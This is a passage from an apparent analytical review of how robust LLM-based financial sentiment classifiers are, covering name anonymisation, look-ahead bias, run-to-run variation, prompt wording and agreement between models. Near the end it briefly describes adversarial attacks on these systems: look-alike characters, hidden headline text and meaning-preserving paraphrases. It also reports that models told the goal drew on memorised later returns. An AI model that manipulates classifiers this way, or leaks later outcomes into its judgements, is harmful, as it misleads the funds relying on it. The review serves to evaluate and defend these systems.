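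To measure the two together, Glasserman and Lin replaced each company's name, and up to 20 of its products, with "Blahblahblah". They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain news for the share price. They then bought the companies with good news, shorted those with bad news, and held each position for a day. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), before trading costs.

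| Headlines | Period | Original | Anonymised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Within training data, 2015–2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Within training data, 2015–2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | After it, 2021–2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After it, 2021–2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

(The paper's text gives the second gap as 4.37 points, which is the difference between the standard deviations. The means differ by 3.10.)

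Glasserman and Lin expected the original headlines to do better within the training period, because memory of later returns can only help. The anonymised headlines did better, so they conclude that distraction hurt performance more than look-ahead bias helped it. The Thomson Reuters headlines cover only S&P 500 companies, which GPT-3.5 has the most information about. For these headlines, the advantage of anonymising seems to continue after the training data ends, though the evidence is borderline.

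Their breakdown of individual answers suggests that anonymising raised the average return by removing less profitable answers. For the Thomson Reuters headlines in the training period, it changed 13.0% of the answers. Most of these went from good or bad to uncertain, and only 0.3% of all answers were reversed. The answers that became uncertain had been right about as often as wrong and had made a small profit of roughly 4 basis points each, compared with 15 for the answers that stayed the same. The name therefore led GPT-3.5 to answer good or bad for headlines that hardly justified either. This is a real fault, but the higher return does not prove that the model's knowledge did more harm than good.

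These results also depend on whether each answer matched the next movement of the share price, so they don't show how often GPT-3.5 misread the tone of a headline. The anonymising was incomplete too, because anyone who remembers the deal can still identify Allergan from "Pfizer to buy Blahblahblah in 160 billion deal".

### What anonymising removes

*Entity neutering*, a method that William Mullins presented at the Universidad de Chile, hides companies more thoroughly. One language model masks the identifying words and rephrases the text until a second model can no longer identify the company. On more than 500,000 news articles, the second model's guesses fell to chance level. Among the articles whose company it could not identify, the original and neutered versions had the same sentiment more than 90% of the time, and they predicted returns about equally well.

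Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, argue that anonymizing text removes more information than it seems to. Their example is a company that lays off 10,000 employees. At a retailer close to bankruptcy, this is a sign of deeper trouble, while at a highly profitable technology company it may show cost discipline. After masking, both sentences read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and a classifier has to give them the same label.

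Wu and colleagues used texts published after the models' training data ends, to keep memory from affecting the comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini score the sentiment of earnings calls and compared the scores with the share-price reaction to each call. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a return 2.49 percentage points higher for the original transcripts and 2.33 points higher for the masked ones. When both scores were included in the same regression, the masked score's coefficient fell by about two-thirds, so most of what it captured was already in the original score. On 52,716 news headlines, masking made only a modest difference when each score was used alone, but the original score again had the larger coefficient when both were included, at 0.31 against 0.13.

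The masks also removed figures and dates, so the loss cannot all come from hiding the company. In a separate experiment on credit ratings, a one-standard-deviation rise in GPT-4o-mini's risk score went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade for the original transcripts and a 4.7-point higher chance for the fully masked ones. Restoring only the names of people, organisations and nationalities raised the masked result to 5.8 points, as did restoring only the numbers. Names therefore seem to carry useful context of their own.

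Masking may also fail to hide the company. After a standard program replaced the names with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.88% of the firms from the rest of the transcript. The neutering method reduced this to 9.04%. Simple placeholders can therefore remove context while leaving much of the model's recalled opinion of the company in its answer.

Wu and colleagues offer a way to find the texts that masking affects most. Write *R* for the original score and *A* for the anonymised one, both in standard deviations from their means, and ρ for the correlation between them. The anonymisation gap is

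gap = |*A*/ρ − *R*|.

With ρ = 0.86, *A* = 0.43 and *R* = 1.5, the gap is |0.5 − 1.5| = 1. Sentiment scores from masked text predicted returns less well when the gap was large. Calculating the gap requires no price data, but the gap for a single text can't show whether masking removed useful context or the effect of the model's prejudice about the firm.

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) swaps names between similar earnings calls instead of blanking them out. The text then reads naturally, but the new names bring in another company's reputation.

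### Separating memory from context

Removing names is more informative as a test than as a permanent filter. The tester scores each text with and without the name, using texts from before and after the model's training data ends. If the name improves the results only on the older texts, the improvement probably comes from memory of the outcome. If the name also changes the scores on newer texts, memory cannot explain that change, and the tester has to decide whether the name is a distraction or legitimate context.

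*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) used this design on trading agents built on recent models. The largest gain before earnings announcements came from a model that was given the stock's name and whose training data probably included the outcome. In a second test, agents predicted which falls in price would continue. Without names, their AUC was at most 0.58, close to chance, while an agent based on Gemini reached 0.73 on named stocks in the 2020 crash. These tests measured trading decisions, but memorized outcomes could also affect sentiment scores from the same kind of model.

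Tests should report results for large and small companies separately. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) found that the model had strong recall for stocks such as Apple and Nvidia but answered almost at random about obscure ones. The paper therefore leaves company names in the text and suppresses the model's memory only for the companies and dates on which the model is unusually confident.

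Another option is to use a model trained only on text that predates the news it scores. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained models only on text that was available at each date. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*, scored news from 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023. They acknowledge that this limits look-ahead bias but leaves the distraction effect, since the model still has associations with each company from its training.

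Human annotators can help distinguish those impressions from useful context. The tester gives one group the new text with the company's name and another group the same text without it. If the name changes the annotators' label for the layoffs but not for a routine notice of an earnings date, it should affect a good classifier's labels in the same way.

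## Changing the run, the instruction or the model

A paraphrase test changes the text and keeps the classifier the same. A tester can also keep the text the same and score it again with the same model and instruction, a different instruction, or a different model. Any change in the label then comes from the run, the instruction or the model, and nobody has to check whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning. However, a new instruction can change what the label means, so two different labels may both be right.

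### Why identical runs can differ

FinBERT gives practically the same output every time, because it always returns the label with the highest score. A prompted model normally draws its answer at random, according to the probabilities of the possible word pieces. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much chance matters. The software divides each score *z* by *T*, which makes the probability of a label proportional to

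*e*^(*z*/*T*).

This example again uses the sentence that scores 2.0 for positive, 1.6 for neutral and −1.0 for negative. The last column is the sum of the three squared probabilities.

| Temperature | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 39% | 3% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 36% | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | Under 0.1% | 79% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

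The top scores for this sentence are close. If the positive score led both others by 4 points, two runs would agree 93% of the time even at a temperature of 1.

At temperature 0 the software takes the highest-scoring piece, so identical requests should get identical answers. They sometimes get different ones because computers round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

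The order changes because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size affects how the software splits up its sums. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) credit the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as the main cause. In the company's test, a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0.

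Rounding can change a sentiment label only if two labels are almost tied. Long answers are more likely to change because each token is another chance for a near-tie, and one changed token can alter the rest of the text. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a one-token label would change in 0.1% of runs and a 500-token answer would change in 39%. Reasoning that a model writes before the label can change in the same way, although different reasoning often leads to the same label.

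Providers also change their software. Khatchadourian and Franco mention an error that Anthropic reported in September 2025 in the program that picks the next token, which caused random anomalies in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes. A fund that scores a headline in March and again in June may be comparing two versions of the software, or two models with the same name. The tester should record the date and exact model version of every score.

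### Repeated runs on financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco measured how often repeated runs give the same output on three financial tasks, none of which was sentiment classification. Five models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, wrote client summaries in a fixed format, and turned plain-language requests into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs.

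At temperature 0, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave identical output every time. On the questions about annual reports, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent in 75% of runs, Mistral-Medium in 56%, and GPT-OSS-120B in 12.5% (two of 16).

The researchers conclude that banks should prefer small models for regulated work. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, since they differ in design and in the software that runs them as well as in size. Sixteen identical runs are also weak evidence of perfect consistency, because by the paper's interval method the true rate could be as low as 81%.

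These figures are weak evidence about sentiment labels, because the test required every character to match. Two answers that reported the same profit in different words counted as a failure, while a sentiment classifier has only three possible answers. The database queries are a closer comparison, because their form is also tightly restricted. They stayed stable even at temperature 0.2, while only 25% to 75% of the outputs matched on the document questions at that setting.

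*QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of quantitative finance tasks, by contrast compares total scores. It tested three commercial models three times each at temperature 0.7, and their totals on the knowledge and reasoning questions had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. This is reassuring for ranking models, but a stable total can hide changes in individual answers, just as stable accuracy can hide label flips.

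*Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) examined repeated runs across a range of finance and accounting tasks. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) cite it in *Same Text, Different Numbers* as finding that averaging several runs of the same model can improve consistency.

A numerical score leaves more room for variation than a label. In *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate one restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have labelled the same review negative in some runs and positive in others. One review chosen as an illustration can't show how common this is, and it isn't financial text. But a fund that converts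 scores into labels should check how many of its texts score near the cut-off, because their labels could change between runs.

### Rewording the instruction

The best early evidence on instructions comes from Aguda and colleagues, who asked three models from 2023 to name the relation between two highlighted items in each of 3,598 passages from company filings. They gave each model six instructions, ranging from a short description to a full one with five worked examples, and ran each instruction twice at each of two temperatures. The figures are kappas.

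| Comparison | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | MPT Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings, two runs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Short and full instruction | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| One and five examples | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| One and five examples with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| All six instructions | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

The top row is the baseline for the others. PaLM 2's agreement was as high between the short and full instructions as between two identical runs, so changing the instruction added no measurable disagreement. For GPT-4, agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.87, and most of that drop must come from the wording of the instruction. MPT Instruct, the smallest of the three with seven billion parameters, varied so much between identical runs that its low figures for different instructions are weak evidence about the effect of wording. A tester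 who compares two instructions without repeating either would mistakenly attribute all the disagreement to the wording.

The design is still worth copying, but these numbers are out of date because the models are three years old. Naming relations is also harder than labelling tone, and GPT-4's accuracy at it, measured against expert labels, was between 58% and 65%.

An instruction also determines the form of the answer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues asked the model Mixtral 8x22B to label every review of one London restaurant as positive, neutral or negative, and separately to score the same reviews from 0 to 1. Some reviews labelled negative had fairly high scores, and some labelled positive had low ones. A fund that switches from labels to scores therefore can't assume that a cut-off score will reproduce its old labels.

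### Telling the model what the score is for

Adding one sentence to the instruction can change the scores. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o-mini score the sentiment of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls on a scale from −1 to 1. One version of the instruction asked only for the score. The other added that the score would later be used to predict the company's monthly stock return.

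Cao and colleagues then simulated buying the 20% of companies with the highest scores and shorting the 20% with the lowest. The table gives the average monthly return, split at October 2023, when the model's training data ends.

| Instruction | Before October 2023 | After October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not mentioned | 1.07% | 2.24% |
| Purpose mentioned | 1.55% | 2.27% |

The added sentence raised returns by almost half a percentage point a month, but only in the period GPT-4o-mini's training data could have covered. If the sentence had improved how the model interpreted text, the gain should have continued after that period. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model told to help predict returns uses patterns it learned from past returns, which makes this a form of look-ahead bias caused by the instruction.

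The hint can also come from earlier in the conversation. When the researchers left the purpose out of the instruction but put an exchange about whether sentiment predicts returns before the request, the effect was about as large. A fund that scores texts in a long chat session, or with a tool that remembers past sessions, may therefore get different scores from one that sends each text separately.

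Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Seeing the goal, missing the truth*, describes a case in which GPT-5 scored the sentiment of the same First Republic Bank transcript twice for April 2023. The score was 0.3 when the prompt did not state the purpose and −0.55 when it did. In the second case, the model's written reasoning referred to the bank's failure on 1 May. An instruction to disregard later outcomes removed only about 45% of the bias.

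The basic instruction may be part of the problem. It names the company and asks for its sentiment in a month after the call, which already encourages the model to use information from outside the text. Boustanifar and Mansouri's instruction asks for the positivity expressed in the supplied passage and forbids outside knowledge, which gives the model less scope to use memorized information. A tester could add the sentence about stock returns to that instruction and check whether the scores still change.

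### Framed facts and investment scores

*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, tested whether presenting the same facts positively or negatively changes a model's assessment. Nine OpenAI models each received 900 prompts covering ten scenarios, such as credit defaults, stress tests and portfolio performance. In one example, reported in EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), a prompt described the same year as either 77% client retention or 23% churn. Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects for client retention and drawdowns (falls in value from a previous peak).

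The models were judging investments rather than labelling tone, so their scores should depend on the facts. Keeping 77% of clients means losing 23%, so a model that scores a firm differently under the two descriptions is inconsistent.

Whether "77% of clients stayed" and "23% of clients left" should get the same sentiment score depends on what the score measures. If it measures the positivity expressed in the text, the first can reasonably score higher. The scores should be equal if they measure what an investor should conclude, as the PhraseBank labels do. We therefore can't infer from the CFA results how often a sentiment classifier fails.

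The experiment is also closer to a paraphrase test than to a change of instruction, because the facts were reworded. The attempted remedies changed the instruction. Defining framing bias in the prompt hardly helped, while presenting both positive and negative views reduced the framing effect most. A separate model that detected and rewrote slanted prompts worked in most cases, but no better than a person doing the same. All nine models came from one company, so models from other providers may respond differently.

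### A different definition or an inconsistent reading

Two classifiers can disagree because they interpret a text differently or because they are performing different tasks. Johnsen and Shasharina's comparison of FinBERT and Claude does not separate the two causes. FinBERT labelled as neutral 44 of the 106 articles that Claude labelled positive or negative. Johnsen adds in *Nine Pounds of Ore for an Ounce of Gold* that the other 1,093 articles in the feed had no direction a portfolio manager could use, so about 91% of the news was neutral under the instruction given to Claude.

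A headline reporting that an analyst has raised a price target from $50 to $51 is worded positively, but few managers would trade on it. FinBERT could therefore label it "positive" and Claude "neutral" without either making a mistake. But if two models use the same definition of positive and only one gives that label to "The company narrowed its loss", at least one has misread the sentence.

To tell these cases apart, a tester can give two prompted models both definitions and compare all four sets of labels. Suppose the two models agree on 92 of 100 headlines under a definition based on wording and on 90 under one based on whether a manager should act, but each model gives the same label under both definitions for only 60. Most of the disagreement between a wording-based classifier and an action-based one would then come from the definition, and only the eight to ten headlines on which the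 models disagree under the same definition would need a closer look. This test can't include FinBERT, which doesn't follow instructions.

The definitions probably differ in *Beyond Sentiment* (2026), which sorts the answers of FinBERT and a LLaMA model into positive and not positive, and finds that the two models disagree on 53.5% of financial articles. The rate is lowest for mergers, at 39.4%, and highest for articles that fit no standard category, at 67.4%. The paper describes these disagreements as opposite conclusions, but a "positive" answer from one model and a "neutral" answer from the other also count as a disagreement.

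The overall disagreement rate is too high to come from random misreading alone. If the models independently called the same share *p* of articles positive, they would disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which can't exceed 50%. A higher rate means that one model calls many more articles positive than the other, or that they tend to pick opposite answers. The first explanation is more likely, and a tester could check it by comparing how often each model answers "positive".

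Even a shared definition can cover very different news. Johnsen and Shasharina note in *Sentiment is not one signal* that an earnings beat, a $5 billion acquisition, an analyst upgrade and an opinion piece usually count equally in a day's average. Two classifiers might agree on the upgrades but differ on the opinion pieces, so it helps to report agreement by type of article.

### Seven models on the same earnings calls

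Boustanifar and Mansouri changed only the model, keeping the text, definition, scale and instruction fixed. The texts were executives' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies in 2024, averaging about 3,900 words per call. Seven models scored every call at temperature 0: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small, DeepSeek's chat model and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers chose models that were cheap in late 2025 because scoring a large collection of texts takes hundreds of thousands of requests.

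The models produced thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty, political risk and several aspects of corporate culture. They agreed most on sentiment, where the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.85 (range 0.77 to 0.90), compared with 0.52 across all thirteen measures.

The models agreed least on the "specificity ratio", even though it was precisely defined: the number of names, dates, amounts and similar items divided by the number of words. Their rank correlation was only 0.23. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and some models reported a tenth of the true word count. When the researchers substituted the correct word count, the correlation rose to 0.47. Rating sentiment requires an overall impression, which these models evidently form in similar ways, but they are bad at counting thousands of words.

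Models can also apply the same written definition differently. In a Best Buy call about import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave a political-risk score of 0.75 and Qwen gave 0.00, although both mentioned the tariffs in their explanations. The instruction lists tariffs as an example of political risk, so Qwen's zero looks more like a failure to follow the instruction than the result of a different implicit definition, which is how Boustanifar and Mansouri explain the gap.

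The models' stated confidence did not help identify the unreliable scores. About 30% of all scores had a stated confidence of exactly 0.80. When the researchers kept only the calls on which both models in a pair reported relatively high confidence, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

The figure of 0.85 is encouraging for sentiment, but it applies to passages of about 3,900 words, where one misread sentence makes little difference. Agreement on single headlines may well be lower.

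### The effect on a regression

Researchers often use sentiment scores to explain stock returns. Boustanifar and Mansouri ran the same regression once for each model, relating the score to the company's abnormal return on the day of the call and the day after. They controlled for company size, valuation, the earnings surprise, industry and quarter.

| Model | Return associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in sentiment |
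|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.4 points |
| Mistral | 1.3 points |
| Llama | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 points |
| Claude | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1 points |
| Qwen | 0.9 points |
| Loughran-McDonald word list | 0.3 points (not significant) |

With all seven models, more positive calls are associated with higher returns, and every estimate is statistically significant. The estimated effect is more than 50% larger with Gemini than with Qwen, and a formal test rejects the hypothesis that all seven estimates are equal. Some of the difference may arise because some models score the calls less accurately, since random error in the scores pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

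For other measures, the choice of model changes the conclusion. The estimates for climate risk range from −0.4 to +0.2, and only Qwen's is statistically significant. A researcher using Qwen would report that investors react negatively to talk of climate risk, while one using any of the other six models would report no significant effect.

Look-ahead bias doesn't seem to explain these results. Only Gemini's training data covered the whole of 2024, and the correlation between its sentiment scores and returns was 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the four models whose data ended before the year began. DeepSeek's data ended in the middle of the year, and its correlation rose afterwards, as the other models' did, instead of falling.

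### Newer models

Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with two models from September 2026, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and Google's gemini-3.8-flash, to see whether the problem persists in newer models. The table shows the rank correlation between the two providers' scores.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
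| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Agreement on sentiment was already so high that it had little room to improve. The newer models are much better at counting, which explains most of the improvement in the specificity ratio. The test covered only two providers, and they had agreed unusually well from the start, so it can't show whether agreement on sentiment among all seven would now be 0.92.

The newer models' sentiment scores are no closer to the word list's than the older models' scores are. The correlations are 0.33 and 0.32 for the newer pair, compared with 0.36 and 0.32 for the older pair. These low correlations are no reason to distrust the models, because a word list misses most of what makes financial text positive or negative. But researchers who replace a word list with a language model change what they measure, as well as measuring sentiment better.

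### Splitting the variation into three parts

A correlation compares two models at a time. To describe all seven together, Boustanifar and Mansouri split the variation in the scores into parts, known as variance components. They write each score as

score = overall average + text effect + model effect + residual.

The text effect is a call's tendency to score high or low with all the models. The model effect is a model's tendency to score all calls high or low. The residual is whatever remains, such as an unusual score from one model for one call.

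Suppose one model scores two calls 0.6 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.4 and 0.0. Both models rank the calls in the same order, and their scores differ by a constant 0.2, which is a model effect. If the second model had scored the calls 0.1 and 0.3 instead, the order would be reversed and much of the difference would be residual.

Each part's share of the total variation tells us what the scores mostly reflect:

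| Measure | Text | Model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Management clarity | 25.5% | 29.1% | 45.4% |
| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% |
| Average of all thirteen | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% |

About three-quarters of the variation in sentiment is common to all the models. The residual for uncertainty is almost as small as for sentiment, so the models rank the calls fairly consistently, but the overall level of uncertainty they assign differs widely from model to model.

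### Averaging over models

These shares make it possible to calculate how much a fund gains by averaging several models. Write *t*, *m* and *r* for the text, model and residual shares, and *k* for the number of models. If the residuals are independent, averaging *k* of them divides their variance by *k*. The reliability of the average for ranking texts is then

*t* / (*t* + *r*/*k*).

The model share is missing because the same models score every text, so their habits raise or lower all the averages equally and leave the order unchanged. With the average shares, one model gives

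34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2) = 0.52,

and seven give

34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/7) = 34.4 / 39.0 = 0.88.

A fund that acts on the level of a score, for example by buying above 0.5, also has to count the models' habits. The formula becomes

*t* / (*t* + *m*/*k* + *r*/*k*).

One model now gives 34.4/100 = 0.34, and seven give

34.4 / (34.4 + 33.4/7 + 32.2/7) = 34.4 / 43.8 = 0.79.

The same sums for other numbers of models show where the gains come from:

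| Number of models | Ranking, average measure | Levels, average measure | Ranking, sentiment | Levels, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

(Boustanifar and Mansouri report averages of 0.84 and 0.72 for seven models. Their figures are lower because they calculate the reliability of each measure first and then average the results, so a very poor measure such as the specificity ratio pulls the average down.)

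For sentiment, adding a second model raises the ranking reliability by 0.08, while adding five more raises it by only another 0.07. A fund with a limited budget would do better to pay for two models and some human checking than for seven models.

The figures for levels treat the chosen models as a random sample of all the models a fund might have used. Differences in level matter less to a fund that always uses the same model and sets its cut-off to suit that model, because the cut-off already accounts for any constant bias. But if the provider retires the model and the replacement scores everything 0.1 higher, a cut-off of 0.5 will let through more purchases even though the news is no better. Running both models side by side for a few weeks would reveal the shift.

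### Averaging over runs

Running the same model repeatedly is simpler than adding another provider, but it removes only the variation between runs, not a misreading the model makes every time. Boustanifar and Mansouri scored each call once with each model, so their residual combines the variation between runs with each model's stable reading of a particular text.

Suppose that 2 points of the 16.1-point residual for sentiment come from variation between runs and 14.1 from stable readings. The 2 points are invented, but variation between runs is probably small for a task like this at temperature 0. With this split, unlimited runs of one model would raise the ranking reliability only from 0.82 to 74/(74 + 14.1) = 0.84, while one run each of two models would raise it to 0.90. Repeated runs are more useful at higher temperatures, or for measuring the noise before comparing instructions.

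Classifiers that return labels need a vote instead of an average. If three models answer positive, neutral and neutral, the majority label is neutral. A three-way split needs a rule, and the safest for a trading system is to do nothing and pass the text to a person. (Whether a group of models is also harder to attack is a separate question.)

### Errors that models share

High reliability means that another set of similar models would produce nearly the same ranking, but that ranking could still be wrong. If all seven models classify "the loss fell" as bad news, they agree perfectly, and the calculation counts their shared mistake as part of the text effect.

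Suppose that 60 of the 74 points in the text share for sentiment reflect the real tone of the calls and 14 reflect mistakes that every model makes. The reliability of seven models is still 0.97, because the formula uses only the total of 74. But real tone accounts for only

60 / (74 + 16.1/7) = 79%

of the variation in their average. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that above 60/74, or 81%, because averaging cancels only errors that differ from one model to another.

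Different language models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They are trained on much of the same public text, so they pick up the same associations between words and good or bad news. In a test like this they also receive the same instruction, and if it is ambiguous, it can mislead them all in the same way. And if the text leaves out something important, such as what analysts had expected, none of them can supply it without going beyond the text.

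Aguda and colleagues found errors that most of their models shared. When they sorted the passages by how strongly the models agreed, accuracy dropped within the fifth with the most agreement. Many of these passages looked easy, and most of the models made the same mistakes as the non-expert annotators. In one passage, about the broker Cowen selling shares in the drug company Dermira, most models chose "agreement with" as the relation, while the experts chose "shares of".

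Voting didn't help much either. Depending on the instruction, a majority vote among the three models had an F1 between 63.3 and 68.8, compared with 64.5 to 68.5 for GPT-4 alone at the same temperature. One of the three was much weaker than the others, so this was not a fair test of voting among good models. Still, GPT-4's answers agreed with each other far more than with the experts' answers, which is consistent with stable errors.

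A common way to save money is to send reviewers only the texts on which the models disagree. Suppose three models agree on 850 of 1,000 headlines and are wrong about 4% of those. Then 34 errors go unnoticed because nobody reviews them. Reviewers should also see a random sample of the unanimous cases. Directional tests can also find shared errors, because they don't depend on agreement between models.

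## Making classifiers more robust and testing the repair

A fund whose classifier labels "the loss fell" as bad news can retrain the model, edit the text before the model receives it, or have a second model or a person check the label. It then has to measure whether the fix helped. In *As LLMs spread, quants confront 'lexical risk'*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, Mannix (2026) reports that users find the uncertainty in generative AI models hard to measure. HedgeNordic (2026) published a test in which small changes to a prompt, such as a change of order, shifted a model's investment outputs. According to the article, a better template probably would not solve the problem, since the next small change could shift the outputs again.

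The table lists five remedies and the nearest task on which researchers have measured each one.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Nearest measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the text | Look-alike letters, hidden text | Company matching in a simulated trading system |
| Training on successful attacks | Paraphrases, misread comparisons | Credit scoring from loan descriptions |
| Combining model types | Errors peculiar to one model | Forecasts from price series |
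| Rewriting into a standard form | Unusual wording | General text classification |
| Passing on uncertain cases | Labels close to a boundary | Emotion labels, marking of students' work |

The last four are still proposals for financial sentiment. No published experiment appears to have measured how often any of them stops a paraphrase from changing the label. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues described robust defences for financial language models as a research gap.

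### Cleaning the text

A cleaning program removes text that a browser would not display and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. It does not protect against paraphrases, which consist of ordinary, visible words.

Rizvani and colleagues built a cleaner that turns Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters before the trading system matches a headline to a company. It undid every such edit in their tests and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. This was almost guaranteed to succeed, because the cleaner reverses the same table of letters the attack used. An attacker can instead choose a character outside the table, such as a vertical bar for the "l" in "Google". Replacing every vertical bar with an "l" would damage unaltered headlines, because publishers use the bar as a separator. A program could make the replacement only where it produces the name of a company the fund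 trades.

Standard Unicode normalisation cannot replace such a table. It converts full-width letters to ordinary ones but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because it belongs to another alphabet. However, if a word mixes two alphabets, someone has usually altered it deliberately, so the system can hold the order and ask a person to check the text.

Hidden text is harder to remove completely. Rizvani and colleagues note that a common method for extracting visible text leaves out words marked "do not display" but keeps words in font size zero. An attacker can also write in almost exactly the background colour. Reading the text from a picture of the page would avoid some of these tricks, but they cite evidence that this is unreliable too. They advise news vendors to store both the raw and the displayed version of each headline, with its source and time, so that an investigator can find out where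 someone altered it.

Cleaning costs so little that a fund should do it anyway.

### Training on successful attacks

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. The developer attacks the current classifier, checks the altered texts, retrains the classifier on the original and altered texts together, and attacks it again. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) used this loop on a general sentiment dataset, generating new attack phrases after each round of training. Leippold and Can Türetken propose adversarial training for FinBERT and FinGPT, and tommijohnsen thinks it would take only modest engineering. Adversarial training should help most with failures that follow a pattern, such as misclassifying reports of falling losses.

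*Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) reports the closest result in finance. Its models predict loan defaults from the descriptions borrowers write on peer-to-peer lending sites. Small edits that kept the meaning could change the models' output substantially. Adversarial training made the models more robust without worsening their predictions, and the robust models reduced mispricing in an economic analysis.

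The setting is similar in financial sentiment, since companies, like borrowers, write the text that a model will judge and gain from a better score. It is less certain that a sentiment classifier can be made more robust without losing accuracy. A loan description is probably a weak guide to default compared with income and past debts, so a credit model can respond less to wording without losing much accuracy. A sentiment classifier has only the wording, and it still has to change its label when "rose" becomes "fell". The standard of correctness also differs, because editing a loan description afterwards can't change whether the loan defaults, whereas editing a headline may change the label that people would give it.

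Schwab and Kriebel also tried topic modelling, which describes a text by the subjects it covers. This gave a more stable picture of the loan descriptions. It would be of little use for classifying sentiment, because "profit rose" and "profit fell" cover the same subject.

Unchecked attack examples can put wrong labels into the training data. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a paraphrasing model trained to attack classifiers and reports a small human check of its output on Financial PhraseBank. Only 59% of the model's successful paraphrases still deserved the original label, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack. Before the attack training, all the model's paraphrases kept the label, but they fooled the classifier only about an eighth as often. If a fifth of a developer's training set consisted of unchecked successful paraphrases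 from the trained model, about 8% of all the labels would be wrong. Wrong labels can do serious damage in larger numbers, as in Balakrishnan and colleagues' antonym experiment, where BERT lost more than 20 points of F1.

Checking edited training examples before using them seems worth the effort. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested models that label each aspect of a text separately, on general sentiment. Models trained on the original data alone scored 62.8% on altered test pairs. Adding edits written by a prompted model raised the score to 68.7%, while adding edits that had passed a validation step raised it to 74.6%, twice the gain. Accuracy on ordinary text also rose, from 87.2% to 88.4%.

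Training on more attack examples does not always help. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) found the best balance for ELECTRA-small, a small relative of BERT, when attack examples made up 10% or 20% of the training data. Performance collapsed at 30% and above, apparently because the model was learning patterns specific to one attack. The researchers then added 715 examples of other kinds, including paraphrases, negations and changed numbers. *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets* (2026), which concerns traders' comments, also reports that earlier studies consistently found diminishing or negative returns beyond an amount that varies by subject.

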